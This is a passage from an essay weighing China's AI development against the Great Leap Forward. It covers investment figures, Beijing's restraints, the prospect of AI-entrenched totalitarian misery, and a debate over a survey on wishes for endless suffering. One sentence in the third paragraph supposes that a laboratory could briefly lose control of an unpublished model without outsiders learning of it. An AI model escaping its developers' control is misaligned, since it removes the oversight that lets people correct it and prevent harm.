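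A failed AI project also wastes money rather than food. The Great Leap Forward took millions of peasants away from the harvest in a country that had hardly any food to spare. Private investors put about $12 billion into Chinese AI in 2025, compared with $286 billion in the United States. Even with the highest available estimate of Chinese government funding, $56 billion, China's total was less than a quarter of American private investment.

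Beijing has also put other goals ahead of speed. It discouraged purchases of advanced American chips after Washington allowed their sale, and it has publicised court rulings against employers who dismissed workers to replace them with AI. The security assessments also slow the release of new models. Mao accepted no such delays in 1958. Scott Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, describes the push to spread AI through the economy as an experiment that is still changing, and includes labour-market disruption among its challenges.

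None of these restraints shows that the party is cautious about dangerous AI. Refusing foreign chips protects Chinese chipmakers, the court rulings protect jobs, and the assessments protect the party. Drexel and Withers's argument about accidents is therefore stronger than their argument about the Great Leap Forward. Outsiders can measure how capable a published model is, but they may never hear that a laboratory briefly lost control of an unpublished one.

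### Harm without hunger

The hunger that made Mao's largest disaster so deadly also helped to end it, because starving people could not farm. A ruler with automated farms would not face that limit. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that as technology gives people more control over the world, less of the harm will come from accidents and natural causes, and more will come from what powerful people want. The most extreme outcome would then depend on what a ruler chose to do to people and for how long.

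An AI-enabled catastrophe might not involve many deaths. Althaus and colleagues point to North Korea, where the regime has caused "only" a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades but has kept most of its 26 million people in misery. As a rough calculation, a famine that kills 30 million people who would each have lived another 40 years destroys 1.2 billion years of life. A regime that made life miserable for China's 1.4 billion people would cause 1.4 billion years of misery every year. Even if a year of misery is only a tenth as bad as a lost year of life, the harm would match the famine's within nine years, and with AI the regime might last far longer than that.

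A ruler who wanted people to suffer would be worse still. The survey of 1,084 people by Althaus and colleagues gives some idea of how common such wishes are. They counted respondents who both agreed that we should create hell if it did not exist and wanted at least 1 per cent of humanity to suffer endless pain. These respondents made up 19 to 25 per cent of those surveyed in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, and 11 to 14 per cent in the United States, Britain and Pakistan.

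Althaus brought up this survey in reply to Dai, who had argued under Delaney's post that belief in eternal punishment was a reason to worry about the West. Dai distrusted the data because one table seemed to show that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58 per cent of humanity deserved endless pain, which he found too crazy to believe. Althaus explained that the table covered an unfiltered sample of 2,980 people, including many who had not paid attention. After filtering, a quarter of Chinese respondents put the share at 10 per cent or more. Dai answered that if so many Chinese participants had been careless, those who passed the filter were probably less reliable too.

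Clare Harris, who analysed the survey, replied that people answering at random would rarely meet all three conditions, and that the main results hardly changed when she included everyone. This is a good reply if careless respondents answered at random. "Forever" was one of 11 possible durations, so if a random answer to the question about hell has an even chance of being yes, fewer than 5 per cent of random respondents would qualify, and they would pull the Chinese figure down. But "forever" was also the last option on the list, and the argument about random answers does not cover people who always clicked the last option.

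Even perfect data about the public would be weak evidence about its rulers. Most of the people living in China in 1980 had also lived there in 1975, yet by 1980 its leaders had abandoned Mao's campaigns and were clearing the names of his victims. The party chooses its leaders from a small group of officials after decades of tests unrelated to their views on hell, and a person may endorse endless punishment in a questionnaire without being willing to inflict it. Even if each country picked its leader at random, the survey would imply only a modest difference. On the figures Althaus gave Dai, 16 to 19 per cent for China and 10 to 14 per cent for the United States, a Chinese leader would be at most about twice as likely as an American one to endorse such punishment.
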